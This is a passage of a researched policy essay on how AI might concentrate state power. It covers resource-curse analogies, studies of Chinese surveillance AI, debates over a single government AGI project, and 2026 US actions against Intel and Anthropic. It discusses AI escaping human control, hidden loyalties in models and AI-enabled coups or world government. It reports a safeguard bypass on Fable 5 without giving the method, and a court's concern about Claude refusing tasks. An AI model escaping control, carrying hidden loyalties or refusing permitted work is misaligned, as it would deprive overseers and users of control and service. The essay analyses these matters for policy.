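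A country's condition before it starts extracting resources also seems to matter. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and a critical press. Its public fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Princeton University describes a model with a similar result, in which regions that had more human and social capital before extraction began are much more likely to avoid the curse. The model also shows that a shock can push a diversified region into dependence that is hard to escape.

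Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is less convincing. They emphasise its $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue, and the country has suffered devastating wars. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show what good institutions achieve.

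Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a fairer comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were extremely poor in the 1970s, each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

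Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which led Oman's ruler to buy support with welfare. Omanis therefore had some influence over a government that hardly needed their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect opponents early and use drones against an uprising. They also expect AI to be worse than oil because it will not run out and could replace the people who run the oil wells, the ministries and the army. None of this has happened in any oil state. Oil states show how rulers act when they do not need taxpayers, but all of them still needed soldiers and officials.

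### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on whether AI helps a government control its citizens concerns an older and narrower technology than today's frontier systems. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China between 2013 and 2020. It counted 9,267 local episodes of unrest in a database of news reports, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. It also identified 28,023 contracts, out of nearly three million government contracts, in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

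They then compared each prefecture, roughly a city and its surroundings, with itself over time. When unrest was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. Officials might have been planning to buy the systems anyway, so the economists also used the weather. Conditions such as thunder make a protest more or less likely on a day when people elsewhere in China are protesting, but have no obvious connection with police budgets. Unrest predicted from the weather led to a larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

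It is hard to tell whether security AI reduces unrest, because the places with the most unrest bought the most of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much protest-prone weather raised unrest in places with different amounts of security AI. Where the stock of security AI was average, one standard deviation more of such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the rise was 0.69, about a quarter less. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that well-run local governments explain the result.

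Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so some other difference between prefectures could explain the result. In the simplest version of the analysis, the estimated effect is significant only at the 10% level, though the evidence is stronger in some other versions. The unrest counts come from news about a country that censors its press, although they were close to Radio Free Asia's. People may also protest less without having fewer complaints. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

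They also found that a year after police departments bought facial recognition, the departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. The state needed fewer people on patrol, but it still needed staff to interpret what the cameras found. The political scientist Minxin Pei, in an interview with Cheung (2024), attributes China's control less to facial recognition than to the party's vast human organisation. MERICS (2025), a research institute on China, likewise describes a party that invests heavily in grassroots surveillance and mobilises local officials to deliver services while enforcing its rules.

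*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) comes closer to showing a government that needs to please fewer people. It compares Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems with counties that did not acquire them at the same time. After acquiring the systems, counties spent more on security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu explains that a dictator who cannot identify his opponents has to keep everybody fairly content, while one who can identify them can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Citizens then lose benefits as well as privacy, although the state still depends on their work and taxes.

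Digital surveillance may also provoke less resentment than human surveillance. Xu's *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged people from taking part in civic life, but digital surveillance did less damage to their trust in one another and to the regime's legitimacy.

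In a later study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI from China, especially after unrest at home. An earlier version of the paper found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The purchases coincide with declining institutions, but governments that were already dismantling checks on their power may simply be more likely to buy. Nobody has yet measured what happens when a state replaces most of its staff with advanced AI.

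### Votes, rival systems and built-in refusals

Citizens would still have their formal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that people will protect themselves through politics, since they will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a government obeys an election result partly because officials and soldiers would desert it otherwise. This shows that elections could fail, but not that they will. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentrated power has to explain why the available means of correction would stop working. Norway's experience with oil suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income.

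The forecasts also depend on AI continuing to improve until it can do almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, among others, for assuming uninterrupted progress. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen doubt that AI will replace most workers, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). If some essential work still needs people, those workers can go on strike. But their leverage would help other citizens only if they used it on those citizens' behalf, which Prussia's nobles did not do with theirs.

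AI could also make citizens harder to coerce. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that advanced systems may use the law on people's behalf better than the people themselves could. The editor whose electricity the minister cut off could then file a well-argued appeal within minutes, and reporters could search years of ministry records for similar cases. Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, told Qureshi in December 2025 that she favours AI tools that help the public make sense of events, and giving several branches of government access to the best systems. If the state ran the only capable AI service, the editor's lawyer would have to rely on the minister's colleagues for it, so these tools would protect her only if she could get them elsewhere.

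Developers can also build limits into the systems that governments use. Forethought recommends that the rules developers write for a model's behavior require it to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. It also wants outside experts to test whether models follow these rules and to check them for hidden loyalties. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to take over the country.

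Unlike human officials, copies of one AI model tend to respond to the same order in the same way. A rule that reliably made them refuse a minister's illegal order would work in every office at once, without relying on anyone's courage. But a legal pretext that got past one copy would probably get past them all, which is a reason to use models from different developers. It is also hard to write a rule that blocks a coup without blocking lawful orders in an emergency.

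Davidson and his co-authors accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. They have more hope for protections that no one person can cancel, such as oversight by a legislature or conditions of use that the developer enforces technically. A minister who wanted a private developer to drop such conditions would have to persuade or compel it, and the company could go to court. If the state owned the developer, the minister might only need to instruct its managers.

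## Is one government-led AI project a greater threat to freedom than several companies?

If a minister controls one of several AI developers, the others can expose abuses and sell equally good systems to the people harmed. A centralized AI project removes those rivals, because it trains all the frontier AI for a country or an alliance, usually with close government involvement. Some people who fear tyranny still favour such a project because they trust private companies even less with so much power.

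### The case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led project in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to build AGI within a few years and superintelligence (AI much smarter than any human) soon afterwards. Once officials grasped its military value, he thought, they would take charge. He forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American companies would merge more or less voluntarily into a government project, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He imagined an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing than to outright nationalization.

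His forecast may still come true, but by late 2026 the government had built nothing of the kind. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. A news report likened it to the Manhattan Project, but its budget is $1 billion, half of it from Japan, according to CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that in October 2026 President Trump chose the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority. Some scholars reject the nuclear comparison itself. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks it is steering AI policy off course.

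Aschenbrenner thought the head of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government. He argued that democracies restrain their armed forces through constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, not by letting many companies keep their own bombs. He also said that AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested, probably referring to OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. The companies' record is as poor as he says, but generals can check a government by refusing orders only while it needs human soldiers.

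He also doubted that any private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for weights. Belfield (2024) reported in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had yet reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs. Stopping a hostile state takes the fourth or fifth. At government sites with that protection, staff may have to work in windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and tell investigators about their finances and drug use. Companies are unlikely to impose such rules unless the government makes their competitors do the same. AI researchers would then be in much the same position as the physicists who needed a clearance from the Atomic Energy Commission to work in their own field.

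Another argument for a single project is that competing companies may neglect safety for fear of falling behind. A single project with a clear lead could delay a training run for three months if tests gave worrying results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a single project would also make a later halt to AI development simpler, because the government would have fewer developers to coordinate.

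### A partnership of allies

Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and the big technology companies would share the cost of training frontier models. He takes as his example the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States led and several allies helped to fund. In a pilot, the partners would order the next generation of AI chips, build one large cluster in the United States and train a single model under strict testing. If the pilot went well, they would repeat it on a larger scale and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects.

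Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership. No law would forbid anyone else to train a frontier model, but without the best chips, other companies would in effect be banned from doing so. They could still build smaller models. Licensed firms would receive the finished frontier model and sell services based on it, much as power stations run on uranium that someone else has enriched.

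Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five, including safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, where misuse includes using AI to erode democracy. He ranks the national project first only on security, and puts it below the companies on resistance to misuse. These rankings are his judgements, but they show that a supporter of a joint project can still think a purely American one is more dangerous to democracy than private development.

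Involving allies would make it harder to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, because several countries would debate a joint project in public before paying for it. The allies would have much less power once the project was running. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and the others to rely on complaining or withdrawing. A president who ignored their complaints would still have the cluster, because it would be on American soil under American guard. Belfield accepts that going from "perhaps four projects to perhaps one" would concentrate power further, and he wants Congress and the courts to oversee the partnership.

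### What changes when the rivals disappear

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the choice more closely in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). By "Western" they mostly mean American, since they expected no serious developers outside the US and China. They call development centralized only if one project does all the pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of building a model. Five companies that each needed a licence for every large training run would still count as five projects.

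They expect a merger to concentrate power, most obviously by removing competitors, who have both the skill to detect an abuse and a commercial reason to publicise it. Hidden loyalties in the project's AI would then be harder to discover.

A single government-led project would also reduce the public's access to strong AI. Competing companies have to sell good systems soon and cheaply, or lose customers. A project without competitors could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best for itself. In the earlier formula for contests between a state and its citizens, this would raise the state's resources and lower the citizens'.

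Finally, a merger would tie AI development more closely to the executive. A president has limited time to supervise AI companies, so a single project would get more of the president's attention than each of several companies would. The project would also gain access to the government's other resources, and the project and the government would each become somewhat less independent of the other.

The designers of a project could reduce all three effects by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, making it publish its risk analyses, and forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company in a competitive market must sell its best products or fail, but a monopoly does so only while government policy requires it, and governments can change their policies.

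They found the effect on racing harder to judge. American companies would no longer race one another, but regulation could also slow them down, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies examine one another's products. The effect on the race with China is even less clear. Combining all the American chips might lengthen the US lead and leave more time to pause, but China might respond by merging its own developers, and the new American project might be slow and bureaucratic. One reader thought merging the American companies would slow AI progress enormously, which would help anyone who wants more time for safety research. But if the government had set up the project to beat China, a pause would be politically difficult however long the US lead.

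Security is uncertain for a similar reason. One project has fewer systems to defend and can get more help from the government, but it is a more tempting target. It might also employ more people than all the companies it replaced. Three companies with 100 employees each have 300 potential spies, while a national project might have 1,000.

A reader of *Should there be just one western AGI project* on the forum LessWrong argued that theft could be more likely with several projects. If a thief has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project, but a 33% chance against each of three companies because he has to divide his effort, his chance of stealing from at least one company is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Forethought's side replied that security has to be good enough, not the best possible, and that the government could probably protect two to five projects to RAND's fourth security level.

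Hadshar and Davidson concluded that centralizing AI development was probably harmful on balance because it would concentrate power, but they called this a very uncertain guess. They thought that how well the government ran one project or regulated several mattered more than which of the two it chose.

### Objections to that verdict

Several companies may not disperse power much. Belfield counted only four or five giants that could work at the frontier in 2024, and Aschenbrenner expected two or three. If rising costs will leave only one company anyway, a government takeover would remove no competition. Hadshar and Davidson answer that rising costs alone need not leave only one. Suppose training a frontier model costs $100 billion and customers will pay $250 billion in total. Two developers could split the revenue and each still make $25 billion. Competition law also discourages monopolies.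 But several companies protect citizens only if they decide independently, as the five electricity suppliers did in the earlier example.

A more serious objection is that the analysis gives little weight to AI that escapes human control, because if nobody can control a system, it hardly matters who is supposed to be in charge of it. One LessWrong reader compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some are deadly. More projects mean more draws, and one deadly ball could be enough. Davidson replied that one responsible developer might also save everyone, by finding a reliable way to control AI or by proving that the usual methods are dangerous.

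Supporters of either position can start from the same numbers. Suppose each developer has a 40% chance of learning to control its AI, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, but the chance that all five succeed is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Five projects are therefore much safer than one if a single success protects everybody, but far more dangerous if a single failure is fatal. Real developers use similar methods, so their results would not be independent, and the number of projects matters less the more alike the developers are.

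Davidson thought one success would help more for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons able to end the world. He later grew more worried about racing, and guessed that two projects would be better than one or six.

Whether a merger is worthwhile also depends on how likely uncontrolled AI is to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar and Davidson put that chance below 10%. Suppose a merger would cut the chance by a fifth but add four percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and treat the two outcomes as equally bad. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the merger adds more risk than it removes, because a fifth of 10% is only two points, but at 50% it removes ten points and reduces the overall risk. Hadshar and Davidson also base their verdict on doubt that a merger would make AI much safer if it pushed China to race harder.

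It might also be possible to centralize training without centralizing everything else. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that would be allowed only to pre-train models and test their safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell them to the public. Only the project would build larger models, so the companies would not race each other at that stage. The project would resemble the owner of the electricity wires in the earlier example, whose wires carry power sold by competing firms.

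This would preserve much of the public's access to AI, but one organisation would still hold the strongest models and decide when to release them. Its rules would have to bind the government as well, since a president who wanted to use an unreleased model would have no other developer to ask. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a single-project plan that they considered robust enough.

### A first developer that governs the world

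A national project would also affect people who never voted for the government that ran it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes what might happen if the first project to build AGI quickly turned it into superintelligence. The project would decide whose instructions its AI followed. If its lead were large enough, it could build an army of machines, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It would in effect become a world government, even if nobody had planned one, and would decide whether to give any of that power back.

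A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could watch it and take it over by force. Nobody has that power over a government's own project, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. An alliance that included those countries would leave even fewer outsiders able to stop it. Forethought still thinks this danger is a reason to prefer an alliance of democracies, because its members could restrain one another. It does not claim that an alliance is best overall.

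The philosopher William MacAskill models an international AGI project on Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A group of countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global satellite network, first under interim rules and later under permanent ones. He prefers it to the Manhattan Project as a model because AGI, like satellites, will probably have mainly commercial uses.

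The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them, with the rest for other countries and companies. A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as what principles to build into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. For these, the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders.

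The partners' protection comes mostly from the rule about founders. Companies could buy shares but not vote, so if they bought all of the 23% on offer to outside buyers, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares. That is just over two-thirds, enough to meet the voting threshold alone.

MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States broke the treaty. Half of the computing power would be in other countries, the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and no one could decrypt the model's weights without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards would restrain a president much better than a right to complain. But MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse to accept the switches.

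People in India or Brazil would have no founding vote. Forethought recommends giving countries outside the project a share of the benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. Pettit would still call these people dominated unless they could enforce those assurances. Forethought argues that a global democracy is unlikely to be feasible, and that moving from one ruler to the representation of a hundred million people is a far greater gain than extending representation from there to eight billion. That may be a reasonable compromise, but it would require most of the world to accept a power it does not control.

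MacAskill has also become less sure of his own proposal. In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he now expects AI progress to accelerate more gradually and thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe.

### Speed, rivals and checks

His change of mind shows how much the answer depends on the speed of progress. If AI improves slowly, rivals can catch up with the leader, and courts and legislatures have time to respond to abuses. If it leaps ahead in a few months, the first developer may face no effective opposition, and it matters far more who controls that developer. The evidence supports neither extreme. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (August 2026) that AI is making rapid progress towards doing AI research by itself, but that it is less clear how much this will speed up further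 progress.

The other two assumptions are how many companies would remain without a merger and whether the checks on a merged project would remain effective. The table compares a national project with private development for each combination. It leaves out the risk that AI escapes control.

| | Checks on the project hold | Checks on the project fail |
|---|---|---|
| **One company would dominate anyway** | The project is better for freedom, because voters and courts can restrain it | The project is worse, because its owner also commands the police |
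| **Several independent companies would remain** | The companies are somewhat better, because customers can still leave | The companies are much better |

A single project therefore looks best when the market is already heading for a monopoly and the government is trustworthy. Fast progress makes a monopoly more likely but also makes checks harder to maintain. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which calls for speed in the race with China, also warns that traditional checks and balances were not designed for so much concentrated power.

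Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to centralize AGI development but proposes checks in case a government does. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to veto new training runs. Staff could dissent anonymously, internal auditors would examine how the project handled risk, and work would stop at thresholds the project had set in advance. She also recommends plans for dealing with an attempted power grab from inside the project.

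Her account of how such a project might start shows a weakness in relying on Congress. The Defense Production Act may let a president, without nationalizing any company, direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice. A president who succeeded could have the project running before Congress had created the board, and would then have little reason to sign a law limiting the project.

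Aschenbrenner thinks some form of government project is inevitable, so officials should start early enough to design it well instead of improvising in a crisis. Hadshar and Davidson agree that an early start would be better if a merger were certain, but they do not think it is. The government could meet its security needs through defence contracts, and it could require the leading company to sell competitors the weights of its older models, so that its lead never became too large. Waiting also leaves more choices open, because a government can merge companies later but would find it much harder to break up a project its own power had come to depend on.

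## How far has public control of AI companies gone in the United States, and who wants more of it?

The US government has not nationalized or announced a stake in any company that trains frontier AI. But since August 2025, it has become a major shareholder in the chipmaker Intel, tried to cut the AI developer Anthropic off from all federal business, and made Anthropic withdraw two models from the market.

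The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats a state takeover as the last step of an escalation. A government first demands information about powerful models, then requires its consent before they are released, then integrates the developers' work into its military and intelligence agencies. It seizes a company only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs. The United States took the first step in 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests and large computing clusters. Most of what President Trump's administration did in 2026 belongs to the second and third steps.

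### The stake in Intel

The Biden administration had awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion to expand chipmaking in the United States, payable as the company finished factories and met production targets. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. The two met four days later, and on 22 August Intel agreed to give the Commerce Department shares in return for faster payment.

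According to Kasanmascheff's *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, the agreement covered $8.9 billion. Intel received $5.7 billion at closing and issued about 275 million shares. It reserved another 159 million shares to release as it earned up to $3.2 billion for making chips for the government. The announced stake of 9.9% includes all the reserved shares. In exchange, the Commerce Department dropped the building and production targets attached to the faster payments. It also gave up its rights to reclaim money or share profits under the earlier awards, according to BetaNews' *US government to acquire nearly 10 percent stake in Intel*. The government therefore gave up some of its power to make Intel build factories in return for a share in Intel's value.

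The formal terms give Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick little power over Intel. Intel stated that the government would have no board seat or special rights to information, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The Commerce Department must generally vote as Intel's board recommends. It may vote differently on some matters, such as those that could endanger the funding agreement or Intel's relationship with Washington, a description loose enough to cover many votes. It can also buy up to about 241 million more shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip factory business falls below 51%.

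The administration used far more power to get the stake than the stake confers. Intel's notes of a call with David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, came to light in a shareholder's lawsuit. Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel* reports that Shapiro warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse, but said this would have consequences he could not predict. The Daily Beast's *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* reports that Intel's lawyers dispute the claim of coercion and say the deal benefited both sides. Trump's account supports the shareholder's claim. He told reporters that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job", and he stopped calling for Tan's resignation once the deal was done.

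The shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued Intel's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department in a Delaware court in March 2026. Investors have a direct complaint because the new shares diluted their votes. Other citizens have no obvious way to challenge the deal except through Congress, which did not vote on it.

The government's stake in Intel has done very well for taxpayers so far, and Mike Dolan of Reuters put its value at about $50 billion in June 2026. But the government lost roughly $10 billion on its earlier investment in General Motors. Sanjay Patnaik of the Brookings Institution makes the best case for the policy in The Cable's *Court challenge threatens Trump's industrial agenda*. He doubts that companies would build the chip and mineral plants the country wants without government support. This is an argument for public funding, but not for taking shares in return, since the Biden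 administration had already promised Intel the money without asking for any.

By July 2026 the administration had made more than 20 such deals, mostly with companies in chips, quantum computing, minerals and defence. Even a small holding can give the government power over a company's decisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute cites U.S. Steel, where the administration used a "golden share", which carries special veto rights, to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

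Officials can also influence a company without owning any of it. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after he resigned over his personal conduct. Trump had publicly urged the board to rehire him, and Nvidia cited assurances from senior officials that his return posed no security risk. Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell its best chips abroad, so the president's opinion of its management matters to its board.

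### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, since 2024. The company's terms forbade them to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without human control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, describes the dispute that followed. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and could not alter the model or switch it off after delivery.

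In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance laws did not anticipate what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both dangerous to national security and indispensable to it.

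Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Several agencies cut off access within days. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries was still emailing Amodei draft contract terms and wrote that "we are very close here".

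The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* gives the Pentagon's best argument, which is that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the people, and that a supplier able to withhold or restrict a vital technology creates a risk even if it intends no harm. The democratic point is serious because no voter chose Amodei, and no citizen could have made Anthropic keep its limits if it had decided to drop them. But Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so the Pentagon could have kept control of its operations by buying from one of them.

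On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the government had denied the company a hearing before acting. The statute Hegseth used, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system, and it did not allow him to order contractors to boycott a company. By then, the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

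Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which a different court reviews. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority held that this requires no malice and that it was enough that Anthropic's training shapes what Claude will do, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks, and it accepted Hegseth's fear that a refusal during a military operation could cost lives. It found that he had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's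 *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The two courts drew opposite conclusions about Hegseth's motive from largely the same events. The California court's account fits the announcements of 27 February better. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", which would be odd language if the dispute were only a failed negotiation over contract terms.

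For now, Judge Lin's injunction blocks the government-wide ban and the boycott, but the Pentagon may still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. Contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this court to grant Anthropic's because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

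If the appeals court's ruling on Anthropic stands, a secretary of war could make a similar case against any other AI developer, since they all shape their models by training them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that will not send staff into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk too.

### Early access and a sudden withdrawal

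On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order about frontier models that are good at hacking. The Treasury, working with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, must devise a classified test of this ability and set the score at which a model counts as "covered", according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

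Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence. On paper, officials gained knowledge and some influence over who gets the strongest hacking tools first, and any developer could decline to take part. A developer that takes part will find its test result hard to dispute because the test is secret. Agencies had until 1 August to design the arrangement, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

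On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reported in October. This showed that the department did not need the developers' consent. Anthropic had released one of the models, Fable 5, to the public three days earlier. The company said that the government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but had given no evidence or details. Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted officials to the problem, which Anthropic considered limited. The models returned on 1 July.

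Officials could defend the order with the reasoning Judge Warren applied to the hydrogen bomb article. If the models could help someone break into hospitals or power stations, losing them for 19 days did users little harm by comparison, and that harm was easy to undo. Evidence about a security flaw can also be dangerous to publish. But a government that doesn't have to show its evidence can make this argument about any model it dislikes, and this one had spent the spring trying to punish the same company. Export controls are also a strange choice here, since they are meant to govern what foreigners get, though the encryption rules of the 1990s affected Americans too.

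Although the June order is voluntary, the episode also gives AI companies good reason to cooperate, because they have watched officials remove a competitor's best product within days of its release. According to Lawfare, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the result amounts to a licensing system in practice. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access.

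### Talks about shares, and the Sanders proposal

In early June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Under his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which remains a proposal, a fund would hold the shares and use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful and promote ones it considered beneficial, according to *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026).

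That same week, the news outlet NOTUS reported that senior officials had discussed government shareholdings with major AI companies, including with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the returns could pay for public programmes or perhaps dividends to households. Trump liked the idea, saying it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". He also said he and Sanders were not far apart on economics. The talks do not appear to have produced a deal by early December 2026.

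The two plans would give power to different people. Sanders wants Congress to create the fund by statute, so legislators would at least debate its rules before it held any shares. Companies would probably challenge the tax in court, since the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. A voluntary deal would involve no such debate, and a company that had agreed to it could hardly sue. Intel's experience suggests that such a deal might not be entirely voluntary. Huddleston and DeHaven raise the same concern about AI companies, whose costs and markets depend heavily on federal contracts, competition law and approvals for data centres.

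### What citizens gained or lost

Most of these measures act on companies, so their effects on citizens are often indirect. The table gives an assessment of each measure under the three concepts of freedom.

| Measure | Non-interference | Effective freedom | Non-domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | No change for most people | Possible gain from public revenue, but weaker guarantees of new factories | Small loss, since companies learned what refusal might cost |
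| Action against Anthropic | Loss for Anthropic and its business partners, mostly blocked by a court | Little change outside government | Loss, which the courts have partly repaired |
| Early access to models | No change while developers can refuse | Possible gain in safety, possible delay | Loss if developers cannot safely refuse |
| Withdrawal of two models | Loss for Anthropic and its users for 19 days | Loss of the strongest tools for 19 days, possible gain in safety | Loss, since officials gave users no reasons to contest |
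| Sanders fund, if enacted | Loss for the companies' owners | Gain if the fund pays for services or dividends | Depends on who casts the fund's votes |

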